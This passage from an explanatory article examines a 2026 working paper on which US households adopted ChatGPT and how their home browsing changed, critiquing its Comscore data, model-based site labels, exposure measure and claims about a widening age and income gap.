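# Generative AI and productivity at home in the study by Blank, Schubert and Zhang

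## The study and the ideas it rests on

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) is a working paper by the economists Michael Blank of Stanford University, Gregor Schubert of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Miao "Ben" Zhang of the University of Southern California (USC). They asked which American households started using ChatGPT, what they used it for, and how the rest of their time online changed afterwards. They focused on unpaid work at home, such as planning a trip, filing taxes or looking for a job, whereas most research on the economics of generative AI concerns paid work.

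Blank, Schubert and Zhang studied browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024, although their main causal estimates use only 42,886 of those households. They conclude that ChatGPT made "productive digital tasks", which they define as online activity that people do not pursue mainly for enjoyment, 76 to 176 percent more efficient. Households that adopted ChatGPT spent much more time on online leisure, while their time on productive tasks stayed about the same. Younger and higher-income households adopted it faster, and the gap in adoption widened through the end of 2024.

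Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or computer code on request, using patterns learned from large collections of existing material. One example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. The user types a question or an instruction and gets a written answer.

### Versions and dates

The study is older than much of the publicity suggests. A November 2025 draft of *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2025) already included the browsing data and the finding about age and income. The researchers had a slot at the economists' annual meeting in Philadelphia on 5 January 2026. The programme for the American Economic Association's *The Impact of Generative AI and LLMs on Publishers, Advertising, Productivity* (2026) listed their work under an earlier title, "Generative AI and Household Inequality". The version now on the preprint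 server arXiv is dated 4 March 2026.

The main result changed between November and March. In the November abstract, adopting ChatGPT reduces households' productive activity online, whereas in the March abstract, time on productive tasks is unchanged. The 76 to 176 percent range appears in the introduction accompanying the March abstract but not in the November introduction. A drop in time on chores would be visible in the records as a saving, but when that time stays flat, the researchers have to infer the saving from something else. In the March version, they rely on an economic model to do this.

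The press coverage came later. Stanford (2026) ran a story in April, and USC Marshall followed with *New Research Reveals AI Is Boosting Productivity at Home* (2026) on 29 April. The USC article circulated again in June, so it is easy to mistake the work for a June 2026 study. In August Stanford published *Younger, wealthier households are pulling ahead on AI’s benefits* (2026), about the same paper.

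No later version or journal publication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. According to the transcript in the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026), Schubert presented this study alongside earlier work on firms at a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta conference on 19 May. The session's moderator, Sudheer Chava, said that one of the two papers was forthcoming in the *Journal of Finance* and that the other would probably reach a top journal too, but did not specify which was which.

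### Household production

Economists call unpaid useful work for oneself or one's household "household production", or non-market work. It has been a standard subject since Gary Becker's 1965 paper on how people divide their time. *AI, household time, and productivity* (Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell, 2026) gives the usual test for separating it from leisure, the "third-party criterion", which counts an activity as production if you could in principle hand it to somebody else. Doing your taxes counts because you could pay someone to do them, but enjoying a film doesn't.

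Blank and colleagues define productive activity slightly differently from the third-party test. Following earlier research on time use, they count education and personal health care as productive, along with shopping, childcare and civic duties. Studying for an exam fails the third-party test because nobody else can learn for you, but they still count an hour on a course website as productive. This matters somewhat because coursework sites are prominent in the browsing people do around the time they use ChatGPT.

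National statisticians leave most household production out of gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of what an economy produces. No money changes hands, so there is no price to record, and Coyle and colleagues point out that statistical agencies collect far less data on unpaid activity than on market activity. Household production would equal a substantial fraction of GDP if statisticians valued it at what it would cost to hire someone to do it.

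Because GDP leaves out unpaid work at home, it can also fall when households become better off. If a family that used to pay an agent $200 to plan a holiday now plans the same holiday with a chatbot, it still has its holiday and keeps the $200, but the agent's fee disappears from GDP. The amount of paid work that could move into the home in this way is growing. Coyle and colleagues cite official US figures showing that eight categories of services that households could partly do for themselves, including childcare and food services, grew from about 11 percent of non-farm employment in 1990 to 15.7 percent in 2025.

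So a tool could bring large benefits at home that barely show up in official figures. Claims of large benefits are also hard to check, because there is no official series on household productivity.

### What people do with a faster tool

Speeding up a task doesn't determine how much time people will spend on it. Suppose a household uses its home computer for ten hours a week, six for chores and four for leisure, and a chatbot halves the time each chore takes. The same chores now take three hours. The table shows some possible outcomes, measuring completed chores by the hours they would have taken before the chatbot.

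| | Hours on chores | Hours on leisure | Total hours online | Chores completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Same chores, more streaming | 3 | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Same chores, computer off | 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Twice the chores | 6 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Even more chores | 7 | 3 | 10 | 14 |

The last row reflects an old idea in economics called the Jevons paradox: when something takes less time or money to do, people may do so much more of it that they spend more time or money on it in total. A household that can compare flights in five minutes may start comparing flights for trips it would never have considered before. People can also use the time they save for activities outside the home. Coyle and colleagues note that washing machines and vacuum cleaners gave people, mainly women, more time for both leisure and paid jobs.

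The fourth row has the same hours as the first, but the household gets twice as much done. Somebody working from browsing records therefore can't tell from hours alone whether the tool did nothing or doubled output.

The findings of Blank and colleagues do not exactly match any of these rows. In the example's terms, they are closer to six hours on chores and eight on leisure, for a total of fourteen. Productive time is flat, while leisure and total time online are up. Because chores still take six hours, the four extra hours of leisure must have come from time that the tracked computer does not record, such as time spent on a phone, watching television or walking. The common summary that people saved time on chores and spent it on leisure is therefore an interpretation of the recorded times, not a direct measurement.

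The interpretation relies on the distinction economists make between time necessities and time luxuries. As total online time grows, a time necessity takes a falling share of it and a time luxury takes a rising share. Schubert explained at the Atlanta Fed conference that somebody with twice as much time on the internet will not plan twice as many trips or do their taxes twice, though they will do somewhat more of such things. A household that goes from ten hours online to fourteen, for example, might be expected to increase its time on chores from six hours to perhaps eight. If it stays at six, Blank, Schubert and Zhang take the missing two hours as a sign that chores have become quicker. The strength of that evidence depends on whether ChatGPT caused the extra time online and on how accurately anyone can predict the eight hours of chores.

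Blank offers two readings of the result, if it holds, in *AI’s big productivity boost?*, an account from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. The "glass-half-full" reading is that people get through tedious tasks more efficiently, and the "glass-half-empty" one is that they don't seem to put the free time into new skills.

### The digital divide

The digital divide is the gap between people who have and use digital technology and people who do not. The idea is decades older than chatbots. Blank and colleagues take it from the scholar Jan van Dijk, whose work links access to earlier technologies with skills, motivation, and social and economic circumstances, as well as with owning the equipment. They call the newer version of this gap the "generative AI divide".

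Every household in their data had a computer and an internet connection, so the gap they measure is in use rather than equipment. They count a household as having adopted ChatGPT if somebody visited the site at least once on the tracked computer, even if that person tried it one evening in 2023 and never returned. This measure misses households that use ChatGPT daily but only on phones.

### Percentage points and log points

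The study's results are in units that are easy to confuse. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. The share of households that had ever used ChatGPT rose from 9.3 percent in the last quarter of 2023 to 16.3 percent a year later. That is a rise of 7 percentage points, and also of 75 percent, because 16.3 is 1.75 times 9.3.

The choice between percentage points and ratios matters most for statements about gaps. If 4 percent of rich households and 2 percent of poor ones use a tool, and a year later the figures are 15 and 10 percent, the gap has grown from 2 percentage points to 5. But it has shrunk as a ratio, because rich households were twice as likely to use the tool at the start and one and a half times as likely a year later.

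A log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm of a quantity. Economists like the measure because successive changes add up. A doubling is +69 log points and a halving is −69, so the two cancel. For small changes, a log point is nearly the same as one percent. Blank and colleagues estimate that productive browsing time rose by 1.1 log points, which is 1.1 percent. For large changes, the two measures differ widely. Their estimate for leisure browsing is a rise of 151 log points, or roughly 350 percent, which would turn one hour of online leisure into about four and a half. That is a large effect to attribute to a chatbot, and a reason to look closely at how they arrived at the estimate.

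### The claims to test

USC Marshall described the study to the public in bolder terms than Blank, Schubert and Zhang use in the paper. Three of its claims are best treated as open questions.

The article credits the researchers with "compelling evidence" that generative AI now brings its largest productivity gains at home, not in the office. Schubert's own headline is more careful: *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*. Whether the gains are largest at home depends partly on whether "largest" refers to hours or percentages. Someone who gets back 25 percent of a 40-hour working week gains ten hours, while someone who halves six hours of online chores gains only three, even though the percentage is higher. Percentages are also comparable only if both were measured the same way, and workplace experiments usually measure how long a task takes or how much a worker completes.

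Blank and colleagues used a model to estimate that ChatGPT users' efficiency gain on tasks was 76 to 176 percent. They could see how long people spent on websites but not what they got done there. Nobody timed users and non-users, although USC Marshall's wording, that ChatGPT users completed tasks that much more efficiently "than non-users", suggests that somebody did. If efficiency means output per hour, the range implies that a one-hour chore would take 34 minutes at the low end and 22 minutes at the high end. Those times are only a rough guide, because the range refers to a "scaled" gain, which is not the same as a plain gain in speed. Schubert told the Atlanta audience that the estimates were "very sensitive to various assumptions".

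**Is the gap widening?** USC Marshall reports that the divide by age and income "is not closing; it is widening", but the study's data end in December 2024, so the gap may no longer be widening. A survey from CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, found that 75 percent of American adults had used generative AI by November 2026, up from 45 percent two years earlier, and that 30 percent used it every day. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, from September 2025, reported that demographic gaps were shrinking, particularly the gap between men and women. That report emphasizes gender rather than age or income, and it counts ChatGPT users where Blank and colleagues count households, so both findings may well be true.

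## How browsing records became measures of use, leisure and productive tasks

The browsing records come from Comscore, a US company that measures audiences for publishers and advertisers. Households let Comscore track their browsing through a program on their computer, in return for incentives such as free software. According to *Social, Search and Direct* (Mitchell, Jurkowitz and Olmstead, 2014), some people at the time volunteered through banner ads, and others agreed to join the panel to get a free program from another company.

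The program logs the address, time and duration in seconds of each website visit. Comscore adds a code for the kind of site and groups visits into sessions, which end after 30 minutes without activity. It discards bot traffic and visits shorter than three seconds. It also records each household's income band, size and city, and the age of its head.

Blank and colleagues couldn't see what people asked ChatGPT. Neither could Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), who also used Comscore data in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*. They could read people's Google searches, because Google puts the search terms in the address of the results page, but a visit to ChatGPT left only the site's address.

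Many academics use a smaller extract, available to universities through Wharton Research Data Services (WRDS). According to WRDS's *comScore* page, it is a subset of the volunteer panel behind Media Metrix, Comscore's main audience measurement product. The extract covers about 50,000 households a year and includes only the main site in each session. Blank and colleagues obtained the raw records, which include every household and every web address.

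Comscore identifies each household by a number attached to its computer. A "household" in the study is therefore one computer, regardless of who uses it, and a family with two tracked computers would presumably count twice.

### From 303,244 machines to 42,886

Blank, Schubert and Zhang started with 303,244 machines and removed those they couldn't use.

| Machines remaining | Number | Removed at this step |
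|---|---|---|
| All machines | 303,244 | |
| After dropping work machines | 291,649 | 11,595 |
| After dropping machines without demographic data | 243,650 | 47,999 |
| After dropping machines with little browsing before ChatGPT | 199,783 | 43,867 |
| In the main causal estimates | 42,886 | 156,897 |

The researchers need a record of what each household did online before ChatGPT existed, so they drop machines with little early browsing. The main text of the March paper requires browsing in at least six months of 2021 and at least one month after ChatGPT's release, but the appendix instead requires an hour of browsing between July 2021 and June 2022. The November draft used the appendix's dates as its base period, so the appendix wording is probably a leftover. The resulting total is also just under the 200,000 households the researchers usually cite.

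By far the largest loss comes at the end, because the main estimates compare the same machine in 2022 and 2024, and most machines don't stay in the panel that long. The 199,783 machines have 1,741,563 quarterly records, an average of 8.7 quarters each out of a possible 16. Padilla and colleagues had the same problem. Their data for 2022 and 2023 covered 1,179,088 people, but only 74,940 of them, about 6 percent, were online on at least four days in every month of the year they studied. This shows how few people researchers can follow for long, though it isn't a dropout rate, because some people joined partway through.

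The 42,886 households therefore kept using the same tracked computer for years. A household that switched to a new laptop in 2023 would drop out unless Comscore's program was installed on the new machine. If people who like new technology replace their computers sooner, the causal estimates underrepresent them.

### Who is in the panel

The researchers compared their sample with internet-using households in the 2022 American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. The last column below is the Census share divided by the panel share, which is the weight each household would need if the researchers corrected for that characteristic alone.

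| | Panel (%) | Census (%) | Census ÷ panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Household income** | | | |
| Under $25,000 | 21.25 | 13.94 | 0.66 |
| $25,000–40,000 | 21.38 | 10.45 | 0.49 |
| $40,000–60,000 | 13.99 | 14.33 | 1.02 |
| $60,000–75,000 | 4.67 | 9.89 | 2.12 |
| $75,000–100,000 | 7.34 | 13.38 | 1.82 |
| $100,000–150,000 | 9.96 | 17.50 | 1.76 |
| $150,000–200,000 | 2.49 | 9.19 | 3.69 |
| Over $200,000 | 18.93 | 11.33 | 0.60 |
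| **Age of household head** | | | |
| 18–24 | 7.19 | 4.09 | 0.57 |
| 25–34 | 9.78 | 16.14 | 1.65 |
| 35–44 | 14.06 | 18.50 | 1.32 |
| 45–54 | 38.63 | 17.69 | 0.46 |
| 55–64 | 16.68 | 18.64 | 1.12 |
| 65 and over | 13.53 | 24.93 | 1.84 |

The panel has too many households at both ends of the income range and too few in between. It also has more than twice as many household heads aged 45 to 54 as it should. In their text, Blank and colleagues mention the shortage of households headed by people aged 25 to 44, but not that the panel has only about half as many over-65s as it should, even though they report a gap between younger and older households.

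To correct for this, they weight the households so that the combined mix of income and age matches the Census figures. A household from an underrepresented group therefore counts for more than one from an overrepresented group. They also fix each household's age and income as of November 2022, so that a pay rise in 2024, for example, can't move it into another group.

Weighting by age and income works only if panel members resemble other people in the same age and income groups. They may not, because they agreed to let a company watch their browsing. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that Comscore's panel is not a random sample of internet users. If people who are relaxed about tracking are also quicker to try a chatbot, the study's adoption rates are too high, and the weighting would not correct them.

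### Labelling 160,000 sites

To measure productive and leisure time, the researchers needed to know what each website is for. No existing list sorted websites by household task, so they used a language model to make one. The list covers about 160,000 sites, up from 100,000 in the November draft, and these sites account for more than 95 percent of all browsing.

Blank, Schubert and Zhang first ran a program that visited each site and copied the title, description and keywords that its owner had written into the page's code. They gave this text to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked for a short description of the site and the five main things people do there. They instructed the model to ignore side activities such as opening an account. If a site offered no description, the model had to rely on the site's name and what it had learned in training.

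The researchers then gave the model the site's description and asked whether the site was mainly productive, mainly for leisure, or part of the web's infrastructure, such as an advertising network. They also asked whether it had important productive and leisure uses. From the answers, they labeled each site productive, leisure, mixed-use or advertising. The advertising label also covers networks that deliver content for other sites and generate many page views that nobody chose to make.

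For a hypothetical public library site, the model might list searching the catalogue, renewing loans, downloading novels, finding homework help and booking a study room. It would probably classify the site as mixed-use, and every minute anyone spent there would count as mixed.

The model's instructions included paid work among productive uses. Blank, Schubert and Zhang excluded employer-owned computers, but paid work done from home on a personal laptop still counts as productive time. Their measure is therefore broader than unpaid household production.

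To check the labels, two of the researchers sorted the 70 most-viewed sites by hand and reworded the instructions until the model's labels mostly matched theirs. The check covered only 70 of 160,000 sites but much of the browsing time, because the top five productive, top five mixed-use and top five leisure sites together account for about 49 percent of it. However, the researchers adjusted the instructions to fit those same 70 sites, and they don't report how often the model was right on others.

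Blank, Schubert and Zhang also tried another method based on the American Time Use Survey, in which the US government asks people how they spent a day. They turned each website activity into a list of numbers representing its meaning, found survey activities with similar numbers, and had a language model choose the best match. They describe the resulting labels as "very similar" to those from the first method but give no percentage, and the new method left many sites without a label. Both methods start from the same lists of five activities, so neither would reveal a mistake in those lists.

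### What the labels do to familiar sites

The table shows the results for some large sites. The last column is a separate score, the number of each site's five main activities that ChatGPT could help with.

| Site | Label | Share of all browsing time, 2021 (%) | Activities open to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Productive | 13.69 | 3 of 5 |
| Amazon | Productive | 2.05 | 2 of 5 |
| Bing | Productive | 1.92 | 2 of 5 |
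| YouTube | Mixed-use | 13.59 | 1 of 5 |
| MSN | Mixed-use | 9.00 | 2 of 5 |
| Facebook | Leisure | 1.89 | 0 of 5 |
| Instagram | Leisure | 0.50 | 1 of 5 |

Google makes up a quarter of all productive time. UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business* notes that Google counts as productive "even if the task is finding crazy cat videos". Gmail and Google Docs are also part of google.com, so a label for the whole address covers them too.

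Giving each site a single label can hide the changes the study is meant to detect. Suppose a household spends five hours a month on Google, four on chores and one looking for films. If ChatGPT cuts the chores to two hours and the household spends the two hours saved looking for more films on Google, the records still show five productive hours, although time on chores has halved and time on leisure has tripled. Similarly, replacing repair videos with music videos on YouTube would leave mixed-use time unchanged.

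Facebook accounts for 1.89 percent of all browsing and 15.48 percent of leisure browsing, not counting adult sites, so leisure is only about 12 percent of all browsing. The same calculation gives about 55 percent for productive sites and 27 percent for mixed-use ones. By this measure, a household that spends ten hours online would have roughly 73 minutes of leisure, and another half hour on Facebook would increase that by about 40 percent. Many people would call most of YouTube leisure too. If the researchers had done so, the same half hour would have been a much smaller percentage of a much larger base.

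### The exposure score

Exposure measures how much of its past browsing a household could have done with ChatGPT instead. The researchers use this measure to predict which households would adopt ChatGPT, and later to estimate ChatGPT's causal effects.

The researchers gave the model each of a site's five activities separately and asked whether people could replace that activity with ChatGPT, "partially or completely". A partial replacement therefore counts as much as a full one. The model worked from a list of 15 kinds of task, including translation, writing, coding help and trip planning. The researchers based the list on Anthropic's study of how people used its chatbot Claude, and added the image and speech features that OpenAI announced for ChatGPT in September 2023.

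A household's exposure is the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites that score 4 or 5:

Exposureᵢ = Σⱼ φᵢⱼ × 1[Eⱼ ∈ {4, 5}]

Here φᵢⱼ is the share of household i's time spent on site j, and Eⱼ is the site's score. The expression in square brackets equals 1 if the site scores 4 or 5 and 0 if it scores lower. The table shows this calculation for an invented household that spent 200 hours on four sites in 2021, using the model's scores for those sites.

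| Site | Hours | Share of time | Score | Counts toward exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 100 | 0.50 | 3 | 0 |
| YouTube | 60 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| Indeed (job search) | 24 | 0.12 | 4 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia | 16 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.08 |
| Total | 200 | 1.00 | | 0.20 |

The household's exposure is 20 percent. Google takes up half the household's time but contributes nothing to this figure, because ChatGPT could help with only three of its five main activities and a site needs at least four to count. Blank, Schubert and Zhang chose this threshold because changing habits takes effort, and they expect people to switch only if ChatGPT can do most of what a site does. If they had counted every site in proportion to its score, the household's exposure would have been about 54 percent.

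Because of the cutoff, a single classification by the model can change measured exposure a lot. If the model had classified a fourth Google activity as one ChatGPT could help with, this household's exposure would have risen from 20 to 70 percent. Average exposure in the study is 10.7 percent, and Google accounts for 13.7 percent of all browsing, so the same change would have more than doubled the average. The model's ratings are also not entirely consistent. It gave Google a 3 and Bing a 2, although both are search engines.

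Blank and colleagues originally used July 2021 to June 2022 as the base period, but in March they moved it back to the calendar year 2021 to leave a longer gap before ChatGPT came out. The longer gap makes it less likely that a temporary upheaval, such as losing a job, affected both a household's exposure score and its browsing after the release.

### What the records leave out

The study's largest omission is phone use. It covers only home computers, although Comscore also runs a separate mobile panel. Comscore's *AI Assistants Head into 2026 on a High Note* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 34.5 million US visitors on mobile devices and 56.4 million on desktop computers in December 2025, up 84 and 83 percent in a year. Those growth rates imply about 19 million mobile and 31 million desktop visitors in December 2024, the last month of the study. Some people appear in both figures, but phones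 were already a big part of how Americans used ChatGPT.

Some of the study's "non-users" were therefore using ChatGPT on their phones. If ChatGPT changed their browsing too, comparing them with the recorded adopters understates its effect.

Leaving out phones can widen or narrow the measured gap between groups, depending on which group prefers them. Comscore's *How AI Is Reshaping the Consumer Journey and Business Decisions* (2026) reports that mobile use of AI assistants surged among older people in the year to March 2026. A panel that tracks only computers would miss that growth and make older people look further behind than they are. It is unclear whether this was already happening in 2024.

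Some of the extra leisure in the records may also have moved from phones. For instance, someone who opens a laptop to use ChatGPT might stay on it to watch videos they would otherwise have watched on a phone.

The records also leave out everything people do offline. If someone finishes a tax return early and goes for a walk, the extra leisure isn't in the records, so the measured benefit would be too small. But ChatGPT can create offline work too, for instance when its advice leads someone to fix a tap instead of calling a plumber. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the researchers discourage using their results to judge how people spend their unpaid hours overall.

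The records also don't show what a task produced. Someone who accepts a wrong answer after two minutes looks more efficient than someone who finds the right one after ten, so the study may overstate the gain if people settle for worse results. The time measurements are also uncertain. Blank and colleagues need minutes because their question is about time, but Padilla and colleagues avoided measuring minutes and counted the addresses each browser called up. They argued that people switch between tabs and do other things while browsing, and that any rule for turning such records into minutes is somewhat arbitrary.

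Mitchell and colleagues explained that when family members share a computer, Comscore guesses who is browsing from clues such as email addresses, typing rhythm and time of day. In 2014, about 61 percent of tracked devices had a single user. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) describes Comscore's US panel as following individuals on both desktop and mobile devices, so either Comscore supplies its data in more than one form or researchers describe the same records differently. Blank, Schubert and Zhang work with data on machines and use the age of the head of the household.

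A 50-year-old's household can therefore count as an adopter because a 16-year-old in it does homework with ChatGPT. This probably narrows the measured gap between young and middle-aged households and widens the one between middle-aged and retired households, since few retired people live with teenagers. It could also distort the results on time use. A child who starts using the family computer between 2022 and 2024 may use it for both ChatGPT and video games, and in the records this looks like a household that adopted ChatGPT and then spent more time on leisure.

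The definition of adoption leaves out other chatbots too. Gholami and colleagues found that 78 percent of the people who used chatbots in Comscore's 2024 data visited ChatGPT, so about a fifth used only its competitors. Blank and colleagues would treat those people as non-users, although they say that most panel members who used another chatbot had tried ChatGPT first. They also require only one visit for adoption, whereas Padilla and colleagues required some chatbot use in three consecutive weeks. If regular use is what changes people's habits, including people who visited only once should lower the average change in browsing among adopters.

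## Who had used ChatGPT, and whether the gap was widening

Adoption rose from 9.3 to 16.3 percent of households during 2024, but the level differed a lot between groups. Blank and colleagues give the rates by income and by the age of the head of the household. The growth in the last column is calculated from their figures.

| | Q4 2023 (%) | Q2 2024 (%) | Q4 2024 (%) | Growth over the year (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
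| All households | 9.3 | 11.9 | 16.3 | 75 |
| Low income | 7.1 | 8.8 | 13.3 | 87 |
| Middle income | 8.1 | 10.4 | 14.3 | 77 |
| High income | 12.0 | 15.3 | 20.3 | 69 |
| Young | 14.1 | 18.0 | 24.1 | 71 |
| Middle-aged | 11.3 | 14.5 | 21.0 | 86 |
| Old | 6.3 | 7.9 | 10.6 | 68 |

These rates come from the 42,886 households used for the main causal estimates. If that group underrepresents people who are quick to try new technology, the true rates were higher.

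The paper doesn't give the cutoffs for its age and income groups. Stanford's August article describes the young group as 18 to 34 and singles out incomes over $100,000. The group sizes fit those limits and suggest that "old" starts at 55 and "low income" stops at $40,000.

The same article compares a rate of 24 percent for households headed by someone 34 or younger with 11 percent for "older households". This overstates the age gap, because 11 percent is the rate for the oldest group only. The rate for middle-aged households was 21 percent. If the age mix follows the Census figures, the rate for all households with heads over 34 was about 14 percent.

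Adoption generally rose with income, and households with more than $200,000 a year were well ahead. The lowest brackets were an exception, with higher rates than this pattern would predict. Blank and colleagues attribute this to students and recent graduates, who have low incomes and use ChatGPT a lot. If they are right, the 13.3 percent rate for low-income households combines this group with households that are poor for the long term, whose rate was probably lower.

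Adoption also varied with exposure, the share of a household's 2021 browsing that was on sites ChatGPT could largely replace. By the end of 2024, 20 percent of the most exposed third of households had used ChatGPT, compared with 12 percent of the least exposed third.

### How much time people spent on it

The adoption rate is a poor guide to how much people used ChatGPT, because a single visit counts as adoption. A better measure is ChatGPT's share of all browsing time, which rose from 0.14 percent in the last quarter of 2023 to 0.40 percent a year later, or from 50 seconds to about two and a half minutes for every ten hours online.

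Those averages include the large majority of households that had never opened the site. Dividing the time by the adoption rate gives roughly 9 minutes in every ten hours of browsing for an adopting household in late 2023, and 15 minutes in late 2024. This assumes that adopters and non-adopters spend equally long online. The estimate suggests that ChatGPT's share of browsing nearly tripled both because 75 percent more households had tried it and because the average adopter's share of browsing time spent on it rose by about 60 percent.

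ChatGPT was still a small site by this measure. Its share in late 2024 was larger than Twitter's in 2021 (0.18 percent) but smaller than Instagram's (0.50 percent), and Google's was more than 30 times as large. This small share is a reason for caution about the big changes in people's leisure that Blank and colleagues attribute to ChatGPT.

The most exposed third of households also spent more of their browsing time on ChatGPT in late 2024, at 0.59 percent compared with 0.27 percent for the least exposed third. Stanford adds that younger and wealthier households were more likely to keep using ChatGPT after they started. The gap in regular use would therefore be wider than the gap in ever having tried it.

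### Three ways to measure the gap

Blank and colleagues write that the gap by income and age "is widening rather than converging over time", and Stanford repeated the claim in April. Whether it is true depends on how you measure the gap. The simplest measure is the difference in percentage points. Two others are the ratio of the two rates and the odds ratio.

The odds are the share of households that have used ChatGPT divided by the share that haven't. At the end of 2024, the odds were 20.3 ÷ 79.7, or about 0.25 (one adopter for every four non-adopters), for high-income households and 13.3 ÷ 86.7, or about 0.15, for low-income households. The odds ratio is the high-income odds divided by the low-income odds, about 1.66.

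Blank and colleagues publish only the adoption rates. The figures below are calculations from those rounded rates.

| | Q4 2023 | Q2 2024 | Q4 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High income against low income** | | | |
| Difference in percentage points | 4.9 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Ratio | 1.69 | 1.74 | 1.53 |
| Odds ratio | 1.78 | 1.87 | 1.66 |
| **Young against old** | | | |
| Difference in percentage points | 7.8 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
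| Ratio | 2.24 | 2.28 | 2.27 |
| Odds ratio | 2.44 | 2.56 | 2.68 |

The age gap grew on all three measures over the year, though the ratio moved so little that it may not have changed. The income gap grew in percentage points and shrank on the other two measures.

In the first half of 2024, the income gap widened on every measure. In the second half, adoption grew by 51 percent among low-income households and by 33 percent among high-income ones, so the gap narrowed in relative terms. The gap in percentage points, which gives the strongest case for a widening divide, rose by only half a point.

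Sampling error doesn't explain the gap's rise from 4.9 to 7.0 points. The low-income and high-income groups each have more than 13,000 households, so chance alone would alter the change by about 0.6 of a point either way, without accounting for the weighting.

Because adoption started near zero, the difference and the ratio give different results on whether the gap widened. When few people use a product, the difference between two groups' usage rates must be small because both rates are close to zero. The difference almost always grows as the product spreads, then shrinks if nearly everybody ends up using it. The ratio tends to fall throughout because the leading group's rate can't exceed 100 percent.

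The next table shows this for two invented groups. The odds in the faster group are always twice the odds in the slower one.

| Slower group (%) | Faster group (%) | Difference (points) | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 8.2 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 30 | 46.2 | 16.2 | 1.54 | 2 |
| 50 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 80 | 88.9 | 8.9 | 1.11 | 2 |
| 95 | 97.4 | 2.4 | 1.03 | 2 |

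These two groups were on the same path, with one some way behind the other. Early on, the gap between them would appear to grow quickly if measured in percentage points, but to shrink steadily if measured as a ratio.

Percentage points are still the right measure for some purposes. A library service, for example, could use the difference to see that 7 more in every 100 low-income households would need to start using ChatGPT to match high-income ones. The ratio is better for showing how much more likely one household is than another to have used it. The odds ratio is better for judging whether the slower group is catching up, because it stays the same when both groups are on the same curve.

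By the end of 2024, 13.3 percent of low-income households had used ChatGPT, a level that high-income households had passed early that year, so low-income households were about ten months behind. The share among old households was 10.6 percent at the end of 2024, lower than the share among young households (14.1 percent) or middle-aged households (11.3 percent) a year earlier.

Although the income ratio fell, non-users in high-income households were still taking up ChatGPT faster than those in low-income households. Of the high-income households that had not used ChatGPT by the end of 2023, about 9.4 percent tried it during 2024, compared with 6.7 percent of low-income households. The low-income group's higher growth rate is partly a result of its lower starting point. However, the odds ratio accounts for the starting point, and it fell as well.

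The age gap widened mainly because old households fell further behind everyone else. Middle-aged households' lead over old ones grew from 5.0 to 10.4 points, while the difference between young and middle-aged households hardly changed, going from 2.8 to 3.1 points. The income gap was mainly between high-income households and everyone else. Low-income and middle-income households were 1 point apart at the end of both 2023 and 2024, although the difference reached 1.6 points in between.

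All of this concerns a measure that can't go down, so the adoption rates could not reveal a group that was losing interest.

### How many people use AI now

The study's data stop in December 2024, and adoption has grown since. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*, a quarterly series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, draws on a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. The share who used generative AI outside work rose from 39.3 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to 54.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

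Bick and colleagues' figure for late 2024 is more than twice the 16.3 percent in the browsing records for the same quarter. Most of the difference probably comes from what each source counts. Bick and colleagues include every generative AI tool on any device and leave out people over 64, while Blank and colleagues count only visits to ChatGPT on one home computer. Blank and colleagues accept that their figure is probably too low.

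Other surveys give quite different levels of AI use, depending on the question. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, which asked about AI chatbots. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organization, shows how often people use AI for personal activities, based on its November 2025 poll of 1,090 adults. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026) counts anyone who used an AI tool in the past month, including at work. The table also includes CCIA's November 2026 survey.

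| Source | Date | Who counts as a user | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORC | Nov 2025 | Uses AI for personal activities, however rarely | 62 |
| NORC | Nov 2025 | Uses AI for personal activities daily | 21 |
| Verasight | Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | Used an AI tool in the past month, at work or privately | 64 |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Feb 2026 | Ever uses AI chatbots | 49 |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Feb 2026 | Uses AI chatbots daily | About 25 |
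| Bick and colleagues | Q2 2026 | Uses generative AI outside work, ages 18–64 | 55 |
| CCIA | Nov 2026 | Has ever used generative AI | 75 |
| CCIA | Nov 2026 | Uses generative AI daily | 30 |

Estimates of any use range from 49 to 75 percent. Verasight and Pew ran their surveys within two months of each other, but their estimates differ by 15 points, probably because many people use "AI tools" that they wouldn't call chatbots. Estimates of daily use are closer together, at 21 to 30 percent, and are higher in the later surveys, as you would expect if daily use is growing. In NORC's surveys, it rose from 14 percent in April 2025 to 21 percent in November.

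CCIA, which represents technology companies, has an interest in these numbers. When it announced the survey, it also reported that Americans prefer national AI rules to state ones and urged policymakers to let people keep benefiting from the technology. The polling firm Morning Consult did the fieldwork, with more than 18,000 respondents over eight surveys, and the daily figure fits with the others. But 75 percent is the highest estimate in the table and is based on the loosest definition. It is best read as the share of Americans who have tried generative AI at some point, for any purpose.

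Blank and colleagues can't tell from website visits who pays for an AI subscription and who uses the free version, and the daily-use figures from Pew and NORC don't separate the two groups either. If richer people are more likely to subscribe, the gap in access to the strongest models is wider than the gap in use.

### Gender, education and income since 2024

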